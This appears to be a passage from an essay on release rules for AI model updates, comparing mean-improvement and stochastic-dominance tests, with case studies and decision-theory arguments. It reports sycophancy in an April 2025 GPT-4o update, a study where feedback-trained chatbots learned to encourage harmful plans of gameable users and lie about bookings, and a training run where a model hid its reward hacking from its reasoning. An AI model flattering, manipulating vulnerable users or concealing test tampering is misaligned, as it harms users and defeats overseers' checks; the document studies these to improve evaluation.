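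Suppose all serious harm in the numerical example occurs in a high-risk context that makes up 10% of tasks. The shares of all tasks could then be as follows.

| Context and policy | −100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, incumbent | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6% | 3% |
| High-risk, A | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% | 4% |
| Other, incumbent | 0% | 9% | 54% | 27% |
| Other, A | 0% | 4% | 50% | 36% |
| Incumbent for high-risk tasks, A for others | 0.1% | 4.9% | 56% | 39% |

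Policy A dominates the incumbent on the other tasks but not on the high-risk ones. If the operator uses A only for the other tasks, the combined policy has a mean of 66.9 and first-order dominates the incumbent. Its mean gain is 7.0 points, compared with 7.3 for A alone and 2.0 for C. In this case, the dominance rule gives up only 0.3 points if the operator can adopt A for some tasks and not others.

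The result depends on recognizing high-risk tasks in advance. If the operator mistakenly sends 5% of them to A, and A does as badly on these as on other high-risk tasks, there will be 100 extra serious harms per million tasks, and the combined policy will no longer dominate the incumbent.

Context also has to predict where the candidate does worse. The signals that Sheng and Lu tried could not do this reliably for single items. Cacioli's results for law and economics suggest that broad subjects may work better, but an operator has to test this for each update.

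Testing many contexts makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the operator needs to use one dataset to choose the contexts and another to confirm the combined policy. Testing contexts separately is also slower, since a context that makes up 1% of traffic takes 100 times as long to test as all traffic together.

Conversations can also move from one context to another, as when a user starts with a translation and then asks about the dose of a medicine. If the operator switches policies at that point, tests that used one policy for the whole conversation no longer apply. The operator can cover such conversations by running tests that include the switch, with the same router that will run after release.

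## Updates whose average gain hid serious harm to a few

The dominance rules refuse candidate A only because the operator in the example records every serious harm and ranks it lowest. In several well-documented cases of harm to a minority, the score omitted the harm or counted it as a success. So for each case we need to know what the score measured and who was harmed. Then we can ask whether a dominance rule would have refused the update, and whether the test was large enough to reveal the harm. Only the ChatGPT cases involve updates to a product in use. The others come from research and training experiments, which show how such harm can arise but not how often it does.

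### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstruct the decision to release this update from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

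In training HH, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday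 it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

Applying dominance to the A/B test would not have helped OpenAI. Each measure had only two possible outcomes, since a user gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, prefers one response or the other, and comes back the next day or doesn't. With two outcomes, a higher average is the same as first-order dominance, so HH beat the incumbent under every rule on the outcomes that employees described. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because users rewarded the flattery.

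Measuring hours of use instead could have been worse. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that these correlations are not causal. Still, if more use counts as a better score, some of the people doing worst get the highest scores. An update that made them use ChatGPT even more would count as an improvement in the highest quantiles.

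### Evidence about the users harmed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases span a much longer period than the few days when HH was in use, so we can't say how many of them, if any, HH caused.

The rollback also did not remove the problem, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, that was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about the last couple of updates, not just the latest. But GG was better than its predecessor at math, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so GG remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

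Comparing a candidate with the incumbent can't correct a harm that the incumbent already causes. If HH harmed more people than GG, HH would have failed a dominance rule that counted harm, and GG would have stayed in use. Reverting to the version before GG would also have been an update, and it would probably have failed a first-order rule that counted correct math answers as well as harm.

There are also legal complaints, but their allegations have not yet led to findings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. In the same week of October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits over mental health harms and the death of a 15-year-old.

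The number of users at risk depends on the definition. Besides the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable, and studies suggest that such people could make up 5–15% of the population. This share is larger because it includes anyone who might be susceptible, not just people who show signs in a given week.

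Suppose a tenth of the users with signs of psychosis or mania get a harmful response from the incumbent in a week, and a fifth get one from the candidate. An ordinary A/B test would need about 266,000 users per version to detect the increase. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI could have run a test of that size. But it would also have needed a way to recognize the harm. Even a detector that caught every user with these signs and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would be wrong about roughly 93% of the users it flagged.

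Testing on difficult conversations reduces the data needed. OpenAI built a set of more than 1,000 mental health conversations that tend to elicit bad responses. An automated grader found that 27% of the previous GPT-5 model's responses met the company's standards, compared with 92% after an update in October 2025. A few dozen conversations would reveal a difference that large. These rates don't describe ordinary use, so an operator can't substitute them for the true distributions in a dominance test, but can use them in a separate condition for release. The grading is also uncertain, since clinicians who reviewed such responses agreed only 71–77% of the time.

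After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some launches. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. These changes resemble the mixed rule more than a dominance rule, because a candidate has to do well on average and also pass separate tests for particular harms.

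### Models that learn to target vulnerable users

Once everyone had HH, its flattery was easy to notice. Harm that reaches only vulnerable users would attract fewer complaints. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months earlier, shows how training can produce such harm. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they made the model more likely to give the kinds of responses that users had liked.

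In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. The others preferred sound advice. Each conversation included background on the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

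This harm raised the training score because gameable users gave better ratings than before. Other users' ratings did not have to fall, so an update like this can pass a dominance test on user ratings. It can pass even if the operator requires dominance separately for gameable users, because their ratings rise.

The answer is different when an independent judge scores the conversations. If 2% of conversations go from adequate to serious harm on the scale in the numerical example, the update fails both dominance rules. That harm lowers the mean by 3 points, but the update would still pass the mean-improvement rule if about 6% of the other conversations went from adequate to excellent.

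The harm in this experiment was not especially rare. A random sample of 210 conversations would include a gameable user about 99% of the time, and four on average. But standard tests did not include such users. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Making a test larger doesn't help if it contains none of the cues that trigger the harm.

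Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results:

- Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer without being much safer.
- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a broken tool, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

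The experiment used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. But their argument requires only that a small minority of real users sometimes reward harmful responses. They found similar behavior in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

The GPT-4o update has since shown that user ratings can push a deployed model toward flattery, although nobody has shown that the updated model singled out vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues recommended examining a model's responses to the kinds of conversations it was trained on, because other prompts may not trigger the behavior it learned. OpenAI now does something close to this by replaying real ChatGPT conversations through a candidate model. This can reveal harm to a small group if the sample includes enough of the group's conversations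 and the grader recognizes the harm.

### Unlabeled subgroups in medical imaging

Medical researchers have known for years that a good average can hide failures on particular kinds of patients. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures in X-rays. A radiologist labeled the fractures by type, which showed that the model had detected only about 90% of the subtle ones.

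A more serious example concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. A widely used type of model had an AUC of 0.87 for this condition, meaning it ranked a random image with a pneumothorax above a random image without one 87% of the time. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain, but only 0.77 for those without. The drain made the diagnosis easier, but a patient with a drain is already being treated. Untreated patients are the ones whose lives are in danger, and they made up only a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set.

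These were new models, not updates, but the same proportions show how an update could do harm. Suppose a new version detects 5 more of every 100 pneumothoraces with a drain and misses 15 more of every 100 without one. Because four fifths of the patients have a drain, the share detected overall rises by

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1 percentage point.

If every detection scores 1 and every miss scores 0, the new version passes both the first- and second-order dominance tests. It fails both if the hospital puts missed untreated patients in a separate, worst category. But it would also fail the mean-improvement rule if the hospital gave those misses more weight, and a missed untreated patient would need to count only a third more than a missed treated one. The hospital therefore mainly needs labels showing which patients were untreated, and a dominance rule adds little here.

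Even with labels, the subgroup may be too small to compare two versions reliably. The hip fracture test set contained 643 fractures, but only 38 were subtle, which is just enough to suggest that subtle fractures are harder for the model. To detect a drop in the detection rate from 95% to 90%, a hospital that tested each version on different patients would need about 340 subtle fractures per version. Finding that many would take close to 5,800 fractures of all kinds for each version.

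Someone also has to find the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three approaches:

1. An expert lists important subgroups in advance and labels them. This revealed the problem with subtle fractures, but it can't reveal a subgroup that the expert didn't think of.
2. An expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns. This is how they discovered the role of chest drains.
3. An algorithm groups similar images, and the researchers look for groups with many errors. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in a group with many errors, compared with 84% in a group with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the algorithm didn't separate the subgroups in a useful way.

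*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the patient attributes that hospitals record, and proposes a method for finding subgroups when those records are incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that small differences in how a hospital acquires an image can also reduce accuracy. Clustering may miss these differences because networks learn during training to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis. A rule that requires dominance in every subgroup therefore protects only the subgroups that the developer has identified.

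### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Measures sometimes miss even common harms. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward without properly doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests for a program it is supposed to write.

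Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning. But features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty had taught the model in the first run to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

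If we assume that the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more often and hiding many more of its hacks.

No acceptance rule could have corrected this from the reasoning alone. If the developer recorded only whether each answer's reasoning mentioned hacking, fewer mentions would count as an improvement under the mean-improvement rule and both dominance rules. The update would have failed all three rules if the developer had counted the hacks themselves. The harm was not in the tail, and about 30 hacks from the start of the run and 30 from the end would be enough to detect the change in the share of hacks that the reasoning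 didn't mention.

### Which rules would have refused the updates

The table compares the rules on the scores the developers or researchers used and on a score that includes the harm. The GPT-4o entry assumes that HH harmed more people than GG did, which is likely but nobody has measured it directly. The pneumothorax entry refers to the invented update above.

| Update | Score used | All three rules on that score | Mean rule if the score includes the harm | Dominance rules if the score includes the harm | Data needed to see the harm |
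|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Ratings, preferences, daily return | Accept | Depends on the weight of the harm | Refuse | Hundreds of thousands of users, or selected difficult conversations |
| Training on feedback, 2% of users gameable | Ratings | Accept | Depends on the weight of the harm | Refuse | A few hundred conversations that include gameable users |
| Pneumothorax example | Share of cases detected | Accept | Refuses if missing an untreated patient counts over a third more | Refuse | Labels and several hundred untreated patients |
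| Google's training run | Mentions of hacking | Accept | Refuses | Refuse | About 30 hacks from each end of the run |

In these cases, switching from the mean to dominance would have made a difference only if the developer had also changed the score to include the harm. With that change, the dominance rules have an advantage in the first two cases, because the developer doesn't have to decide how many pleased users make up for one who is badly hurt.

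### GPT-5 and the cost of a safer model

These cases all involve harm from accepting an update, so they make strict rules look better than they may be. A strict rule could also have blocked the replacement of GPT-4o and the improvements that came with it. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-5 flattered users less and was more likely to challenge delusions. Clinicians compared the version updated that October with GPT-4o in difficult conversations and found that it gave 39–52% fewer undesirable responses. A separate comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

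But some users felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. One goal that followed was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI then let customers choose among several personalities, including a friendly one.

Some users stayed attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI decided to retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users, possibly about 100,000 people, still used it every day. Many of them objected that its successor, by then GPT-5.2, was cold. They felt a real loss, but the warmth they valued is hard to separate from the constant validation that had harmed others.

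GPT-5 resembles candidate B. If the score had included both user satisfaction and serious harm, and GPT-5 had produced fewer of the conversations that users liked best, it would have failed the first-order dominance test. OpenAI would then have had to keep GPT-4o, which gave harmful responses more often. GPT-5 could have passed the second-order test, as B does.

GPT-5 might have failed the mixed rule too. If the rule averaged only satisfaction, and satisfaction had fallen, GPT-5 would have failed no matter how much it reduced harm. A developer who wants to replace a harmful incumbent therefore needs a rule that counts reductions in harm in the candidate's favor, which a limit on additional harm doesn't do.

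GPT-5 shows that a safer policy can take away something that some users value. But because OpenAI released it, the case can't show what people lose when an operator holds back a good update. Those losses rarely leave a record, whereas a harmful release leads to complaints and lawsuits.

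## Whether many decisions or background uncertainty make the average enough

The rules so far apply to one conversation at a time. But an operator handles millions of conversations, and its product is only a small part of what happens in the world. Two mathematical arguments suggest that, on this larger scale, the policy with the higher mean also stochastically dominates the other. If the arguments are right, requiring dominance adds little to comparing means.

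### Adding up many conversations

Suppose an operator cares only about the total score over n independent conversations. With one conversation, candidate A scores at least as high as the incumbent 79% of the time. With 100, A's total is at least as high about 96% of the time, because its expected lead of 730 points is 1.7 times the standard deviation of the difference in totals. With 1,000, A's total is lower in fewer than one comparison in ten million. By the law of large numbers, as n grows, any candidate with a higher mean than the incumbent has a probability approaching 1 of scoring at least as high in total.

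Even so, A's total never dominates the incumbent's in the first or second order, because A is always more likely to produce the lowest possible total. That total requires serious harm in all n conversations, which has probability 0.003ⁿ with A and 0.001ⁿ with the incumbent. Candidate B's total never dominates in the first order either, since its chance of n excellent results is 0.25ⁿ, against 0.30ⁿ for the incumbent.

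For someone who cares only about the total, A's failure hardly matters. Over 100 conversations, A is more likely than the incumbent to fall below a given total only if that total is under roughly 500 points, or 5 per conversation. Each policy has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ of scoring that low.

### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused but said he would accept 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses, the chance of coming out ahead is above 99%, but the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

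Samuelson proved that this answer can be inconsistent. If people who maximize expected utility would refuse a bet at every level of wealth within some range, they should also refuse any sequence of such bets that keeps their wealth within that range. They would refuse the last bet whatever had happened before it, which leaves a sequence one bet shorter. They would refuse the last bet of that sequence too, and so on back to the first.

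The same reasoning applies to A. Take a person with the utility function −exp(−s/r), where s is the total score and r is the person's tolerance for risk, in points. Because the conversations are independent, the expected utility of the total is

−(E[exp(−S/r)])ⁿ,

so the number of conversations never changes which policy this person prefers. Anyone with r above about 29.7 points prefers A, and anyone with a lower r prefers the incumbent, whether for one conversation or a million.

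Other people can reasonably change their minds as the number of bets grows. Samuelson warned that a long sequence may be worth accepting if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, recounts that Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, and others later gave examples of expected-utility maximizers who refuse one bet but accept many. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to consistently choose the option with the highest expected value over a large series of decisions. Zhao concludes that the mean should guide each decision to the extent that people should consider the whole series when making it.

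Samuelson also criticized the standard behind the 96% figure, which is to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. That standard can rank options in a circle. Suppose X brings a small gain with probability 51% and otherwise a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z brings a small loss with probability 51% and otherwise a large gain. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z. But Z probably beats X, because X comes out ahead only when it brings its small gain and Z brings its small loss, which happens 26% of the time.

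He advised the colleague to ask for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Insurers similarly divide risks among many owners, each of whom bears a small part. An operator can share the cost of compensation this way, but not the injury itself. Serving more users adds risks without making anyone's injury smaller.

### When a total does dominate

Aubrun and Nechita (2007), in *Stochastic Domination for Iterated Convolutions and Catalytic Majorization*, found almost exact conditions for dominance in large numbers. For scores with a minimum and a maximum, the candidate's total dominates for every sufficiently large n if:

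- E[exp(tS)] is higher for the candidate at every positive t and lower at every negative t.
- The candidate's mean, lowest possible score and highest possible score are all higher.

Conversely, if the total dominates for even one n, all these conditions hold, though some may be ties.

The conditions on t correspond to different attitudes to risk. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) describes (1/t) log E[exp(tS)] as the guaranteed score that a person with a constant attitude to risk would value as much as the uncertain score S. People who avoid risk have negative values of t, and people who seek it have positive values. A higher mean is enough only for the risk-neutral person, at t = 0. Everyone with a risk tolerance below 29.7 points objects to A, so A fails.

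The same paper has a result for organizations in which many people choose independently. Their combined outcome is guaranteed not to be dominated only if they all use the same measure, which must be one of these scores or a weighted average of them. This gives a developer with many product teams a reason to use one measure throughout, but not necessarily the mean.

On a scale with four fixed scores, two policies usually have the same lowest and highest possible scores, so the strict conditions don't apply. In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, which compares the information in large samples, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) give an example in which a tie at the extremes prevents dominance however large the sample.

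Repetition can still repair a failure in the middle of the scale. Suppose a new candidate halves serious harm to 0.05% and gives 10.95% useless, 49% adequate and 40% excellent results. It fails the first-order test because 11% of its outcomes score 0 or lower, compared with 10% of the incumbent's. It also fails over two conversations, where its total is 0 or lower 1.30% of the time, compared with 1.18% for the incumbent. Over three conversations, the figures are 0.20% for the candidate and 0.26% for the incumbent, and the candidate passes at every other threshold too. Adding repetitions can also undo dominance. In one of Aubrun and Nechita's examples, dominance holds for two repetitions, fails for three, five and seven, and holds for every number from eight on.

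### Errors that every copy shares

All these results assume that conversations are independent, but every copy of a deployed model has the same parameters. If training introduces a flaw, it is present in every conversation. The flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, reached everyone within days.

Suppose nobody knows whether A has such a flaw. With probability 99% it doesn't, and A causes serious harm in 0.1% of conversations, like the incumbent. With probability 1% it does, and A causes serious harm in 20.1% of them. The overall probability for any one conversation is still

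0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.201 = 0.003.

In theory, testing one conversation at a time would show no difference between this A and the original. Over a million conversations, this A will probably cause about 1,000 serious harms, but it has a 1% chance of causing about 201,000. With the flaw, its mean score is about 34, below the incumbent's 59.9, so as the number of conversations grows, the probability that A has the higher total approaches 99% instead of 100%. Testing before release can reduce the remaining 1% risk, because a flaw this common would show up within a few dozen conversations, but a flaw that appears only under new conditions might not.

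### Adding noise to both policies

The second argument doesn't need repetition. It adds the same independent uncertainty to both options, such as the uncertainty about everything else that will happen to a person or a company. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that if a candidate's mean is higher than the incumbent's, there is some independent random quantity Z such that

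candidate's score + Z first-order dominates incumbent's score + Z.

The converse also holds when Z has a finite mean, because dominance implies a higher mean. The result extends to any finite list of options with different means, so with enough noise of the right kind, everyone who respects first-order dominance has to rank the options by their means.

The noise works by averaging the gap between the two distribution functions. With F for the incumbent, G for the candidate and f for the density of the noise, the candidate's advantage at threshold x is

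∫ [F(t) − G(t)] f(x − t) dt.

For A, F − G is negative only between −100 and 0, and its net area equals the gain in the mean, 7.3. If the noise is spread out enough for f to be nearly constant over the 200-point scale, the large positive areas outweigh the small negative one at every x.

The difficulty is in the far tail, where f can change quickly. Laplace noise with scale λ has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/λ), so it falls by the same factor with each additional point. For any threshold x at or below −100, the probability that a policy's noisy score falls at or below x is

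½ exp(x/λ) × E[exp(−S/λ)].

Only the last factor differs between policies, and lower is better. With a scale of 25, it is 0.293 for A and 0.240 for the incumbent, so A does not dominate. With a scale of 30, it is 0.249 for A and 0.251 for the incumbent. A is then ahead at this threshold and every other, so it dominates. A starts to dominate at a scale of about 29.7, which is also the risk tolerance at which a person switches to A.

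### How much noise, and from where

The noise that A needs depends on the score for serious harm.

| Score for serious harm | Smallest Laplace scale that makes A dominate |
|---|---|
| −100 | 30 |
| −1,000 | 485 |
| −3,000 | 7,200 |
| −3,750 or lower | no scale is enough, because A's mean is no higher |

B has a smaller mean gain than A and needs noise of scale 149 to pass, whichever of these scores is used. With Laplace noise of scale 30 and serious harm scored at −100, the first-order rule therefore accepts A, which triples serious harm, and rejects B, which doesn't increase it.

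For bets on money, modest background uncertainty can be enough. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, consider an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. If uncertainty about wealth follows a Laplace distribution, a standard deviation of $156 is enough to make accepting the bet stochastically dominate refusing it. For a bet of $550 against $500, a standard deviation of $7,785 is enough. They cite a survey in which 71% of a bank's wealthy clients refused the larger bet, and infer that such people either violate dominance or judge the bet separately from their other risks.

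Whether A dominates depends on the shape of the noise as well as its size. Normal noise cannot make A dominate, however large its standard deviation, because its tails are too thin. But with a standard deviation of 1,000 points, A falls behind only about 34 standard deviations below the mean, so the failure is again undetectable in practice. Pomatto and colleagues obtain exact dominance by mixing normal noise with a small share of thicker-tailed noise.

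An operator's other conversations can't supply those tails, because their scores have a minimum and a maximum. A theorem in *The asymptotic comparison of random walks on topological abelian groups* (Fritz, 2020) applies the same conditions to repetition and to bounded noise. A violates them, so no bounded noise makes it dominate. The uncertainty would have to come from outside the product and be independent of how the policy performs. Conversations served by the same model also fail the independence requirement, because they can share a flaw.

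### Tarsney's dominance-only theory

The philosopher Christian Tarsney discovered the effect of background uncertainty independently, and in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) he uses it to propose a general theory of choice, in which an option is permissible unless another option first-order dominates it. That sounds far too permissive. In isolation, a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives doesn't dominate a 51% chance of saving ten, so the theory would allow either.

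Background uncertainty changes this for anyone who cares about the total value in the world. They are uncertain how many beings exist and how well their lives go, and none of their options resolves that uncertainty. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty must have thick tails, partly because giving any credence to a thick-tailed distribution makes the overall distribution thick-tailed.

A candidate is sure to dominate if W/V, where V and W are the areas in Leshno and Levy's violation ratio, exceeds the largest ratio between the background densities at any two values no farther apart than the width of the score range where the options differ. For A, W/V is 7.5/0.2 = 37.5 and the range is 200 points wide, so any Laplace scale above about 55 is enough. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the exact calculation gave a threshold of 29.7.

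Tarsney's main example is an action that causes one death with probability 50% and saves two lives with probability p. Its expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.25. Suppose the background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the center. The action then dominates doing nothing when p exceeds about 0.2523, so the theory's threshold is almost the same as the expected-value threshold.

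Stochastic dominance stops agreeing with expected value when the expected value comes from a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. If the action might save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.00025, but it dominates only when p exceeds about 0.0030, twelve times as much. Tarsney estimates that a long shot dominates saving one life for certain only if its probability is at least roughly one divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If that width is a billion lives, a long shot with a chance well below one in a billion never dominates, however many lives it might save. Tarsney considers this an advantage, because maximizing expected value would require people to give up large and likely benefits for almost impossible ones.

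The same feature has a worrying consequence for tail harm. Suppose an update adds one point to the world's total, except that with probability p it causes a catastrophe. If the background is a Laplace distribution with a scale of a million points, keeping the incumbent dominates updating only if p is at least about one in a million. Below that, Tarsney's theory permits the update no matter how bad the catastrophe is. The mean-improvement rule would reject the update if the catastrophe's score were low enough, and an acceptance rule that requires dominance would reject it at any p. The acceptance rule is stricter than Tarsney's theory because it rejects an update unless the update dominates the incumbent, while Tarsney's theory rejects an update only if the incumbent dominates it.

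### Objections to Tarsney's theory

Tarsney uses the case of Methuselah, the only being in the universe, to explain why uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect a decision on Earth. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. But if a box will also add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands, whichever he chooses, the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 years. He then no longer has a reason to prefer the certain 100 years.

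Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, rejects stochastic dominance as a full replacement for expected value because he finds it absurd to say that neither of two options is better whenever neither dominates. Sempere would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail, such as those with infinite payoffs.

The theorem also requires the background total to be independent of the value of the action being evaluated. It therefore doesn't apply as stated if, for example, we are unsure which beings are conscious, because that uncertainty affects both the background total and the value of helping particular beings. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) derives separate conditions for risks that depend on one another.

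### What is being added up

Both arguments apply to someone who values a total, such as a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally or an owner who cares about a company's profit. For them, the drawbacks of a dominance rule may well outweigh its extra protection.

However, the sum depends on the distances between scores, so scores from a reward model that only ranks responses can't support either argument. The table also shows that no amount of noise helps A once serious harm scores −3,750 or lower, so someone still has to decide how low to score serious harm.

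Assuming that scores add up also limits which risk measures can be used. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, shows that a measure that adds up across independent risks and responds consistently to mean-preserving spreads can depend only on the mean and, where it is finite, the variance. A does better than the incumbent on both, so every risk-averse measure of this kind ranks A higher.

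Someone who cares about each person's outcome has no reason to add the outcomes together, because a user who suffers serious harm doesn't receive the points from other people's excellent results. The rest of that user's life could serve as the background noise, but only if it varied enough on the same scale. With serious harm at −3,000, the noise would need a scale of 7,200 points, which is 72 times the difference between a useless answer and an excellent one.

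Both arguments are even weaker when the operator sets a fixed limit on harm. If the operator counts only serious harms and prefers fewer, the incumbent first-order dominates A in a single conversation. This dominance remains after adding independent noise to both sides, as Pomatto and colleagues point out, and after adding up independent conversations. Over 10,000 conversations with each policy, A is almost certain to have the higher total score, but the probability that it also causes a larger number of serious harms is about 99.9%.

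## Arguments for and against requiring dominance

An operator who won't let other users' gains offset one user's injury can't appeal to repetition or background noise to justify testing only for average improvement. Requiring dominance still needs a further argument, and much of the dispute is about why the current policy should stay when neither policy dominates the other.

### Two principles about dominance

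Nearly every theory of rational choice forbids choosing an option that another available option dominates. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed exception among theories of how people ought to choose. The dominating option is at least as likely to turn out as well as any given outcome, and no more likely to turn out as badly, so neither hope for a good outcome nor fear of a bad one is a reason to choose the dominated option.

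A dominance rule for updates is much stricter, because it forbids every change except to a policy that dominates the incumbent. In the numerical example, an operator who only has to avoid dominated options can choose A, B or C, but not the incumbent, which C dominates in the first order. The first-order update rule allows a change only to C. If the developer had never built C, an operator avoiding dominated options could choose any of the remaining policies, but one following the update rule would have to keep the incumbent.

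Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, defend only the weaker principle. They study rules that turn data into decisions and judge each rule by the whole distribution of losses it would produce over repeated samples. They reject a rule if another has an equal or better distribution in every possible state of the world and a strictly better one in at least one.

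One of their examples shows how this differs from comparing means. To estimate three unknown numbers from one noisy measurement of each, a statistician can report the measurements unchanged or shrink them toward zero with the James–Stein estimator. The James–Stein estimates have a lower mean squared error whatever the true numbers are. But when Manski and Tetenov simulated 100 million cases in which all three numbers were zero, the James–Stein estimates were more likely to have the very largest errors. A slightly modified formula seems to avoid this problem.

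Discarding dominated rules usually leaves many rules to choose from, and Manski and Tetenov say there is no consensus on how to choose among them. They give current practice no special status, and they call the unequal error rates of conventional tests "illogical" from the perspective of decision theory.

### Three premises

The argument for the stronger principle can run as follows:

1. The developer doesn't know the right utility function, or serves people who have different ones.
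2. An update should be defensible to all of them.
3. Unless they all agree that the update is at least as good, the incumbent stays.

If premise 1 covers every non-decreasing utility function, a developer who accepts all three premises can adopt only candidates with first-order dominance. If it covers only the concave ones, the developer can adopt only candidates with second-order dominance.

Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, worked out a theory of choice with this structure. He dropped the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options and added an assumption of inertia, under which the person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. The disagreement in his theory is about probabilities. Let u be the person's utility function and P the set of probability distributions they consider admissible. As *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025)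 states the condition, the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent exactly when

min over p in P of {E_p[u(candidate)] − E_p[u(incumbent)]} ≥ 0.

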